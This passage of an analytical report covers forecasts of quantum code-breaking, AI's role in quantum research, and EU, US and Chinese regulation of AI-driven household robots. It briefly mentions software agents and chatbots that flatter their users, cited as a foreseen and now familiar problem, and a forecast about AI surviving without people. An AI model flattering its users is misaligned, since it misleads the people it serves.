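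Secrecy about the use of AI causes a different error. A forecaster might see the better codes and decoders but credit them to human ingenuity. She would then expect progress to continue at its old rate, even if AI had raised the rate and was about to raise it further. Or she might credit AI with too much, because AI companies gain from exaggerating what their models contributed. Researchers also tend to publish successes and not failures, which makes a field seem to progress faster than it does.

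Indirect signs of AI's use in quantum research sometimes become public. Robert Huang of the Oratomic team told a friend in Google's quantum group that he was using AI and "seeing lots of crazy results". A few months later, Google advertised for a quantum researcher to build AI-based "discovery pipelines". Google told Ostrovsky that it had published research on AI for quantum error correction for years, so the advertisement may have been unrelated to Huang's remark. Job advertisements are weak evidence, but they appear earlier than papers.

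### The 2002 report, 24 years later

The oldest well-known forecasts about convergence are in *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 American report on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. It lists 20 visions and claims that, with the right decisions and investments, people could achieve any of them within 20 years, or by 2022. A separate passage about intelligent machines looks 50 years ahead. The table shows grades for five of the report's predictions.

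| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People anywhere can instantly get the information they need, in a form that suits them | 2022 | Largely true for anyone with a smartphone, but about a third of the world's population was still offline |
| Wearable sensors inform everyone about their health, pollutants and other hazards | 2022 | Partly true: watches measured heart rate and sleep, but few people wore a pollution sensor |
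| Fast connections between brains and machines transform factory work and control cars | 2022 | False: brain implants were still in small medical trials |
| Robots and software agents become far more useful because they work in ways compatible with human goals and personality | 2022 | Too vague to grade |
| Intelligent machines might create enough wealth to feed, clothe, house and educate everyone | About 2052 | Not yet due |

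This is a mixed record, and five predictions are too few to judge the whole report. The report also gave no probabilities. Six successes out of 20 would have been an excellent result if its contributors had given each vision a 30% chance, but a poor one if they had been nearly certain. The condition about decisions and investments makes the grading even less certain, because a defender can always blame a failure on a lack of money.

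The predictions that did best are mainly about information technology. Phones and watches needed better chips, networks and sensors, but they do not seem to have needed a merger with biology or cognitive science. The report's editors could argue that they did depend on nanotechnology. In *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations*, Bainbridge and Roco (2005) pointed out that some transistors were already only 50 nanometres wide, and they counted work at that scale as nanotechnology. By this definition, almost any product with a modern chip counts as convergence, so the prediction that technologies would converge could hardly fail.

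Bainbridge and Roco also wrote that conference participants had moved on from asking whether convergence would have an impact to asking "how and when". Only a few years had passed since the first report, so very little of what it predicted could have been checked. In a chapter of the same volume, Bruce Tonn imagined software agents that constantly praise and flatter their owners, and asked whether people might become addicted to them. Chatbots that flatter their users have since become a familiar problem. The idea was perceptive, but Tonn gave no date or probability, so it counts for little in a track record.

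### Quantum forecasts since 2020

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, made a forecast that others can check more easily. Jaime Sevilla, who had argued a year earlier that quantum computing hardly mattered for AI alignment, and the physicist Jess Riedel collected data on quantum computers built since 2003. For their main forecast they used 39 data points on superconducting machines. They extrapolated two kinds of record, the largest number of physical qubits and the lowest error rate, and combined them into "generalized logical qubits". This is the number of physical qubits divided by

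[4 × log(√10 × p/10⁻¹⁸) / log(0.01/p) + 1]²

where p is the error rate of a two-qubit gate, 0.01 is the threshold for error correction and 10⁻¹⁸ is the logical error rate they wanted. At an error rate of 0.1%, the expression comes to 63², so one logical qubit takes about 4,000 physical ones. They assumed that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 4,100 logical qubits, or 16 million physical qubits at that error rate.

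To estimate the trend's uncertainty, Sevilla and Riedel resampled their data 1,000 times and fitted new lines to each sample. This gave a median date of early 2050 for breaking RSA-2048, with a 90% interval from mid-2039 to mid-2058. They considered the model optimistic because it followed only the best results, ignored the trade-off between many qubits and low error rates, and assumed that exponential progress would continue. They therefore offered the interval as a starting point for further thought rather than an exact statement of their beliefs. When they used only data from 2014 onwards, the dates were much earlier.

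Their model held fixed the error-correcting code and the number of logical qubits needed to break RSA-2048. According to Ivezic, a 2025 paper has since reduced that number to 1,730, and denser codes have reduced the number of physical qubits needed for each logical one. So the model was optimistic about hardware but overestimated how many physical qubits an attack would need.

One of their predictions is already due. They gave less than a 5% chance that superconducting hardware would achieve proof-of-concept fault tolerance, defined as one generalized logical qubit, before 2026. At an error rate of 0.1%, this would take about 4,000 physical qubits, and the best machines that Gershteyn and Alber list have about 1,200. By that definition the prediction was right. But Google had already shown in 2024, with a quantum memory, that error correction could make stored information last longer. Someone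 who read only the words "proof of concept" could reasonably have expected that result to come later.

Experts' forecasts were earlier than the model's in 2020, and still are. Sevilla and Riedel cite a survey in which half of the experts thought it likely or very likely that a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 by 2035. Gershteyn and Alber found a similar gap in 2026. The surveys they used centre on 2038 to 2040, while their model of hardware and requirements centres on 2052. They gave the two equal weight, and the combined forecast has two peaks. Its median, about 2046, falls between them, where the probability is lower.

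The combined estimate of a one-in-six chance by 2035 depends almost entirely on the expert surveys. Giving the surveys a quarter of the weight lowers the estimate to about 8%, and giving them three quarters raises it to about 24%. Both results are possible only if the surveys imply about 32% and the hardware model almost zero. The one-in-six figure is therefore roughly half the experts' estimate, and the hardware model provides no independent support for it.

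Company roadmaps imply the earliest dates for breaking RSA-2048 encryption. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) extrapolated three manufacturers' published roadmaps and found that QuEra's hardware could break it in 2028, IonQ's in 2033 and IBM's in 2034. The researchers consider the roadmaps too optimistic, particularly QuEra's.

None of these quantum forecasts specifies a rate of AI progress. The table below compares them with forecasts about robots and AI from earlier sections.

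| Forecast | Subject | Result | Role of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and Riedel | Breaking RSA-2048 | 2039 to 2058 (90% interval) | Not an input |
| Mosca and Piani | Breaking RSA-2048 in under 24 hours | 28–49% within ten years | Left to each expert |
| Gershteyn and Alber | Breaking the signatures of Bitcoin and Ethereum | About 17% by 2035 and 60% by 2050 | Not an input |
| Binder | Growth of a fully automated economy | Output doubles roughly every year | Assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work |
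| Davidson and Hadshar | Growth in the number of robots | Doubles in about a year at first | Assumes abundant AI |
| Cotra and Lee | AI that can survive without people | Cotra: over 50% within ten years; Lee: under 10% within 20 | Part of what they forecast |

The robot forecasts by Binder and by Davidson and Hadshar estimate what happens if AI becomes very capable, but not what robots will do if it doesn't. A planner who combines them with the unconditional quantum forecasts is mixing forecasts for one scenario with forecasts averaged over all scenarios. Some questions about AI also depend on progress in robotics. For example, a well-known question about general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus requires a system that can assemble a model car, so slow progress in robot hands could delay the question's resolution even if AI could do everything else.

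Less is known about how quantum computing affects AI forecasts. In *Quantum Computing*, an undated note from around 2020, Sevilla listed as an open question how quantum advances would affect AI timelines, and he knew of nobody working on it. He thought progress would first require better forecasts of quantum computing and a better understanding of how extra computing power affects AI in general. Quantum computers have so far given AI developers almost no help, so this gap probably does little harm today.

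### Questions about the links themselves

Survey organisers could ask for conditional forecasts. They would replace a single question about whether a code-breaking quantum computer will exist by 2036 with three: how likely it is if AI reaches a certain milestone by the end of 2028, how likely it is if AI does not, and how likely AI is to reach the milestone. The milestone has to be something outsiders can check, such as an AI system designing a working error-correction scheme better than any published one, with people only setting the goal. If an expert gives the same answer to the first two questions, the expert believes that knowing whether AI reached the milestone would not change the forecast for the quantum computer. If the answers are 60% and 18%, to use invented figures, AI is one of the most important things to watch.

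Asking all three questions also reveals inconsistent answers. If an expert gives conditional probabilities of 60% and 18%, and puts the chance of the milestone at 50%, her answers imply an overall probability of 39%. If she separately says 55%, she hasn't thought through at least one of her answers.

Conditional forecasts have two drawbacks. Only forecasts for the branch that happens can be scored, so organisers need many questions, preferably with early deadlines, to identify good forecasters. And a large difference between the branches doesn't prove that AI causes the quantum progress, since investors might be investing heavily in both fields. The cause matters a great deal to an official who hopes to delay code-breaking by slowing down AI, though not to one who only wants to know whether the two technologies will arrive together.

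Between surveys, forecasters can follow indicators for each link. A chapter by Evan Michelson in Bainbridge and Roco's volume measured convergence by government spending, university programmes, alliances between firms and patent citations. Most of these show how much people want fields to combine. Patent citations come closer, because they show inventors in one field using ideas from another, but they still don't show that anyone worked faster as a result. More direct indicators might look like this:

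| Link | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Quantum to AI | Total time to train a useful model with a quantum computer, including loading the data, against the best classical method |
| AI to quantum | How much AI-designed codes and decoders improve on the best human designs under the same hardware assumptions |
| Quantum to the security of AI and robots | Share of robots and AI services whose signatures a code-breaking machine could still forge |
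| AI to robots | Hours of human help per robot after a switch to a stronger general model, with the same hardware and tasks |
| Robots to AI | Share of the work of building chip factories and data centres that robots do |

For quantum computers, forecasters should also publish separate estimates of the hardware that will exist and the hardware needed to break encryption. A survey could ask for the size of the largest reliable machine at the end of 2028, and for the smallest credible design that breaks RSA-2048 in a day. Readers could then update the second number when a new paper appears, instead of waiting a year for the next survey. Ivezic proposes something similar, with scores for the number of logical qubits, the number of operations they can perform before failing, and their speed. He argues that such measurements are better than opinions. They show how far existing hardware is from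 what is needed, but forecasters still have to judge how fast that gap will close.

Policymakers can set a security deadline without a firm forecast of when the threat will arrive. Gidney supports NIST's plan to phase out vulnerable encryption after 2030, although he does not expect quantum computers large enough to break it by then. He explains, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

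## Laws and oversight when the technologies are combined

Most laws regulate AI models, machines and software security separately, so a product that combines them must comply with several laws. The European Union has detailed rules for all three, and a household robot sold there shows how well those rules fit together.

### A household robot in the European Union

Suppose a company wants to sell a humanoid robot to European families. A general-purpose AI model in a data centre chooses the robot's next action, a small model on board controls its movements, and the company sends signed updates over the internet. Such products are close to the market. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) reports that the company Figure began testing its third humanoid in homes in late 2025, and that Unitree's R1, which can be used at home, costs $4,900.

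In the European Union, the AI Act covers the model, the Machinery Regulation covers the robot's physical safety, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of its software. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed some of the AI Act's duties and changed how the Act treats machinery.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
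| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to fine those providers |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws that carry out the new Product Liability Directive |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
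| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in machinery and other regulated products |

The model's provider has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These duties are the same whether the model runs a robot or a chatbot.

The rules for the machine changed more. The AI Act used to list machinery in Section A of its Annex I, where the Act's requirements for "high-risk" AI apply directly. These requirements cover matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where only a few articles of the Act apply. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the explanatory part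 of the law (Council of the European Union, 2026), the two laws might otherwise overlap, and machinery needs a "sectoral approach".

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the result a "two-year limbo". Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages, and nobody can find out why because the system kept no record. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but the article argues that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

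The gap would exist even if machinery had stayed in Section A, because high-risk duties for products in that section also start on 2 August 2028. The move to Section B could lengthen the gap, because Section A duties start on a fixed date, whereas those for machinery depend on the Commission finishing its work and on neither Parliament nor the member states objecting. Delay is a reasonable worry, since late technical standards were one reason for the Omnibus.

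### When a robot is not a machine

The household robot may fall outside the EU's Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, but it is unclear whether a humanoid that cooks, cleans and carries things is a "household appliance" in the same sense as a washing machine.

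AI in a product is high-risk only if the law requires an outside body to assess the product and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The Omnibus clarified that AI used only for convenience is not a safety component, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. A model that controls whether a robot carries boiling water past a child should therefore count as a safety component, even if it is marketed as a convenience.

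An appliance might not meet the second condition, because the radio directive lets manufacturers assess physical safety themselves. The Omnibus adds that an outside check on radio interference alone does not make a product high-risk. A robot classed as an appliance could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even if it is as strong as one classed as a machine.

| Classification | Main product law | High-risk AI requirements |
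|---|---|---|
| Household appliance with a radio | Radio Equipment Directive | Probably none |
| Machine | Machinery Regulation | Through new machinery rules, by 2 August 2028 |
| Medical device, for instance a robot sold to treat patients | Medical Devices Regulation | Directly from the AI Act, from 2 August 2028, if an outside body must assess the device |

The EU's general product safety rules would still apply to the appliance, but they are not specific to AI. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) counts them among five frameworks that makers of consumer robots have to follow. Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* says the Omnibus also did not settle where machinery AI ends and medical-device AI begins in surgical robots.

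### Who answers for an injury

Suppose the robot spills boiling water on a visitor. In *Physical AI: embodied AI gives rise to new legal requirements* (2026), the law firm CMS explains that the new Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products and makes their manufacturers liable without fault. The visitor would have to show that the robot was defective and caused the injury, but not that anybody was careless. The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim in complex cases and requires defendants to disclose relevant evidence.

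The cause of the spill affects who else may have to pay.

| Cause | Who probably answers | Most relevant safety law |
|---|---|---|
| A joint failed | The robot maker, and possibly the supplier of the joint | Machinery Regulation |
| The model misunderstood an order | The robot maker, and possibly the model's provider | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements by August 2028 |
| An attacker forged an update | The robot maker, if its security was inadequate | Cyber Resilience Act |
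| Another company connected the robot to a different model | Possibly that company, if the change was a "substantial modification" | Machinery Regulation |

The Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements are relevant to the forged update because failing to meet them can influence whether a court finds a product defective (Chambers, *Product Liability and Safety*, 2026). The Act requires makers to provide security updates for at least five years in most cases, and for longer if the product can be expected to stay in use beyond that. It calls for state-of-the-art encryption but does not name post-quantum cryptography, so a regulator would have to decide whether a robot with a vulnerable key fixed in its chip is still acceptable.

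The forged update would also trigger overlapping duties. The maker would have to send a first warning within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act, and tell the machinery authorities immediately if the robot was unsafe. If recordings from the home had leaked, data protection law would require another report. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids one duplication, because high-risk AI that meets its requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's security requirements. The Omnibus repeats this rule in the AI Act only to make it more visible. In November 2025 the Commission separately proposed a single entry point for many kinds of incident report. This would reduce the maker's paperwork, but someone would still have to connect the reports.

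### What the separate laws miss

Supervision is divided too. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, it also supervises many AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, but not those in products such as machinery. National authorities would therefore supervise a robot even if the same company made both the robot and its model.

Those authorities may struggle to inspect the AI. The Machinery Regulation lets them ask for a product's source code or programming logic if they need it to check safety, but it defines source code as the installed software in a form that humans can understand. A neural network's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can understand by reading them, and the robot's main model isn't installed on the robot. An inspector could obtain the program that sends camera images to the data centre and still learn very little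 about how the robot makes decisions.

Another gap concerns cooperation between the two companies. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery rules must reflect, but Article 25 is not among them. The model's provider must still give some documentation to companies that build on its model. But a robot maker investigating an injury might need test access to the exact version of the model that was running, and on a plain reading of the text it would have to negotiate for it.

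Updates to the model may cause the most trouble. Suppose a robot passes its safety assessment in January and the model's provider releases a better version in June. The AI Office might examine the new model for large-scale dangers such as help with cyberattacks, and the robot's update system would correctly verify every signature. The hardware would be unchanged, but neither check would test whether the new model can safely handle boiling water with the same hands. The Machinery Regulation makes the robot's maker responsible for keeping its products in conformity, but to do so the maker has to know that the model has changed and test the combination again.

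Old designs may also stay on sale. According to the recitals, a company that sells one unit of a system directly under the AI Act before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Commission will have to decide whether robots under the machinery rules get similar treatment, and whether a new AI model counts as a change of design. If a new model doesn't count, a robot first sold in July 2028 could run a 2031 model under the rules that applied when it was first sold.

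### Why compute thresholds do not count quantum processing

The AI Act has stricter rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are calculations, such as additions or multiplications, with numbers stored to a limited precision. Providers of such models must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

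A common estimate of the number of training operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per weight to calculate the output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. A robot model with three billion weights trained on the same number of tokens would need 2.7 × 10²³, about a thirty-seventh of the threshold. In the household robot, the stricter rules would therefore probably apply to the model in the data centre and not to the one that moves the arms.

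A quantum gate changes the amplitudes of a physical state rather than doing arithmetic on stored numbers, so it adds nothing to the total under the Act's definition. There is also no obvious way to convert gates into operations. Suppose a developer used 10¹⁵ gates on 60 logical qubits during training. The Act would count these as zero. Counting each gate as one operation would give 10¹⁵, a ten-billionth of the threshold. Simulating the circuit directly on a classical computer would mean updating up to 2⁶⁰ amplitudes for each gate, which comes to about 10³³ operations, or 100 million times the threshold. None of these figures measures how capable the finished model is.

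This gap isn't urgent, because nobody has shown that a quantum computer can train a useful large model faster than classical computers can, and the best theoretical results reduce memory use rather than the number of operations. Ordinary progress in training methods weakens the threshold much sooner. If training methods become twice as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes about 1.25 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

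The Act already has a partial remedy for both problems. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can place a model in the stricter group because of its test results or number of users, regardless of how the developer trained it. The Commission could also ask developers to state in their technical documentation whether they used quantum hardware for training or to generate training data. Data generation is the more plausible use, and the declaration would take almost no work for developers who used no quantum hardware. Working out a conversion between gates and floating-point operations does not seem worthwhile until a quantum method can train a useful model.

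### The United States and China

An American company can generally sell the household robot without government approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees household products, mostly acts after something has gone wrong, and companies must report a serious hazard within 24 hours of learning about it. Other agencies cover cars, drones, workplaces and medical robots. States set some of the rules for AI models. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, so quantum gates do not count toward its threshold either.

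In China, many companies that offer generative AI to the public must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. Robots come mainly under the industry ministry, whose 2023 guidance on humanoids is largely a plan for building an industry. Chinese regulators may therefore examine the model before it reaches the public, while American regulators would mostly deal with the robot after it was on sale. Neither country seems to have a general rule requiring anyone to test the model and the robot together.

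### Three kinds of export control

US export controls treat chips, quantum computers and robots as unrelated goods, and measure each in a different way.

| Technology | What US rules measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips (rules of October 2023) | Calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value, and performance relative to chip area | The main limit is a score of 4,800. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 |
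| Quantum computers (rules of September 2024) | Number of physical qubits together with the error rate of two-qubit gates | A machine with 34 qubits counts if at most one gate in 10,000 fails. One with 2,000 qubits counts at any error rate |
| Robots (long-standing rules) | Ability to work in special conditions | Robots built for explosive surroundings, strong radiation or altitudes above 30 kilometres |

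The quantum limits probably cover a code-breaking machine, since even the smallest recent design needs about 10,000 atomic qubits. They don't stop better error-correcting codes from spreading, because US rules generally do not restrict published research. A published method that reduces the number of qubits needed for an attack helps every country building the hardware, including those that cannot buy it.

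Ordinary humanoid robots fall outside the robot category, and adding them would give the United States only limited leverage. VerWey reports that Chinese firms are taking the lead in supplying key hardware and that China leads the world in robot installations. American companies such as Nvidia and Meta release some of their robot models openly, hoping that others will build on them. China also has leverage because many robot motors need rare-earth magnets. Since April 2025 it has required export licences for several rare-earth metals and magnets made from them.

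Separate controls on each technology can miss combinations such as the household robot. A buyer could import the body legally and connect it to a powerful model in another country. The chips running the model would stay abroad, and renting computing power over the internet has generally not counted as exporting chips. This gap matters little for a household robot. It would be more serious for a military robot, though an army would be unlikely to want its robots to depend on a foreign data centre that someone could switch off.

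### Publishing a way to break encryption

In March 2026 two teams had to decide how much to reveal about attacks on elliptic-curve encryption. Google published the size of its improved quantum circuits but kept the circuits themselves secret. To show that they existed, it released a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof works roughly like this:

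1. Google wrote a public program that takes a circuit as a secret input.
2. The program runs the circuit on 9,024 test cases and checks the answers. An ordinary computer can do this because the part of the attack under test is plain arithmetic on zeros and ones.
3. It chooses the test cases from a digital fingerprint of the circuit, which makes it hard for Google to select only cases that work.
4. It counts the qubits and the gates that are expensive to run.
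5. Other software produces a short proof that the program ran on some circuit and that the circuit passed. Anyone can verify this proof without seeing the circuit.

According to a passage from Google's paper, quoted in a reader's comment on Aaronson's blog post *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, one circuit used at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The attack appears to repeat this circuit, since the whole calculation takes up to 90 million such gates. The 9,024 tests of the circuit cannot show that it is right for every input. If it failed on one input in 1,000, it would have about a one in 8,000 chance of passing them all, but if it failed on one in 10,000, the chance would be about 41%. Such rare failures might not matter much in practice, because an attacker can run the calculation again.

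Aaronson had never seen anyone announce a new mathematical result this way, and doubted that it would help for long, because other groups now know that a smaller circuit exists. One of his readers recalled that in 2017 someone announced an attack on a conventional encryption product without giving the details, and others worked out the attack within a week. Another suggested that Google might simply be protecting its intellectual property.

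Aaronson's first thought was of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, the physicists who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the result. Cryptographers he respects rejected the comparison, telling him that their field has decades of experience with dangerous results and that "the answer is that you publish".

The cryptographers have the better argument. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a fault before they publish it, but replacing the world's public-key encryption takes many years, so there is no comparable date to wait for. No existing quantum computer can run Google's circuits, and organisations need to know now how large a dangerous machine would be. Google's approach gives them that number, but because it withholds the circuits, outsiders cannot study them to estimate how much further they could shrink.

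The Oratomic team, by contrast, briefed US officials and then published its error-correcting codes. Its chief executive, Dolev Bluvstein, would not tell Ostrovsky which agencies the team had spoken to. Aaronson said the National Security Agency and NIST would normally have a say in such a publication. The briefing gave one government early notice, but a cybersecurity researcher at Cloudflare described the two results as "a real shock".

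The team was less open about its use of AI. According to Ostrovsky, the draft of its paper did not mention that AI had helped to derive the main results, though the team planned to give details in a later publication. Withholding the prompts and search programs might slow imitators a little, but leaving readers unsure how much AI contributed makes later results harder to forecast. A paper could state that a language model found the codes, and roughly how much they improved on the team's own attempts, without explaining how to repeat the search. This gap seems the easiest part of the problem to fix, since a journal or funder could ask for that information.

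### Joint oversight or existing regulators

The Marconi Society thinks combined technologies need their own institutions. It recommends continuous global monitoring and governance that matches the speed and interconnection of the technologies. It does not say who would run the monitoring, what companies would have to report or what would happen after a warning.

Opponents can answer that "convergence" is too vague to enforce. A robot vacuum cleaner with a phone app may contain machine learning, motors and encryption that a quantum computer could break. A law on converging technologies that covered it would also cover much of what an electronics shop sells. To exempt it, officials would need a test based on something else, such as the robot's strength or the number of people it could hurt, and that test would then decide what the law covered. A foresight body would have similar trouble choosing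 which combinations to study, because the World Economic Forum's 238 component technologies form 28,203 pairs and about 2.2 million groups of three.

The European Parliament made a related argument, though not about quantum computing, during the negotiations over the Omnibus. According to *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026), Parliament wanted to remove machinery, toys, connected devices and medical devices from the AI Act because other laws already regulated them heavily and a second layer of rules would add duplication and cost. The final deal removed only machinery.

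The best reply from supporters of joint oversight is the case of an old robot that receives an updated AI model. Every regulator can do its job properly while nobody tests the combination. This failure is specific enough to regulate without defining convergence. But it also suggests a modest remedy that needs no new institution. The Commission could use the new machinery rules to require a robot maker to repeat the relevant safety tests whenever the model changes, and to require the model's provider to announce changes in advance. The second duty might also need a change to the AI Act.

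Existing regulators would also have to act early enough. The Machinery Regulation lets the Commission add a category of machine to the list that gets stricter checks. The Commission must consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect and whether it is reversible, along with accident data from at least the previous four years. If the number of household robots doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold in four years, so the oldest data would describe a small and probably unrepresentative group. The Regulation partly allows for this, because uncertainty about how to assess a new technology can justify the strictest treatment of a machine that poses a serious risk.

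Waiting for a demonstrated capability before regulating works worst for code-breaking. Aaronson compares asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. He expects the size of the numbers quantum computers can factor to rise quickly once error correction works, so there may be no harmless early demonstration to serve as a warning. A robot maker that waits for one cannot replace the keys in the chips it has already sold. It therefore makes sense to require quantum-resistant signatures in long-lived robots before anyone has built a quantum computer that can break current ones, while a rule for quantum-trained AI models can wait for evidence.

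The Omnibus already includes some practical steps towards joint oversight. It requires the Commission to request technical standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. It also allows member states to set up schemes for testing high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions, with safeguards for the people involved. A scheme for household robots could test a new AI model in an existing robot in a small number of homes, with machinery inspectors, AI specialists and security experts reviewing the same results. If they kept finding faults that none of their separate checks had caught, that would be good evidence for creating a permanent joint body, which would then know what to look for.
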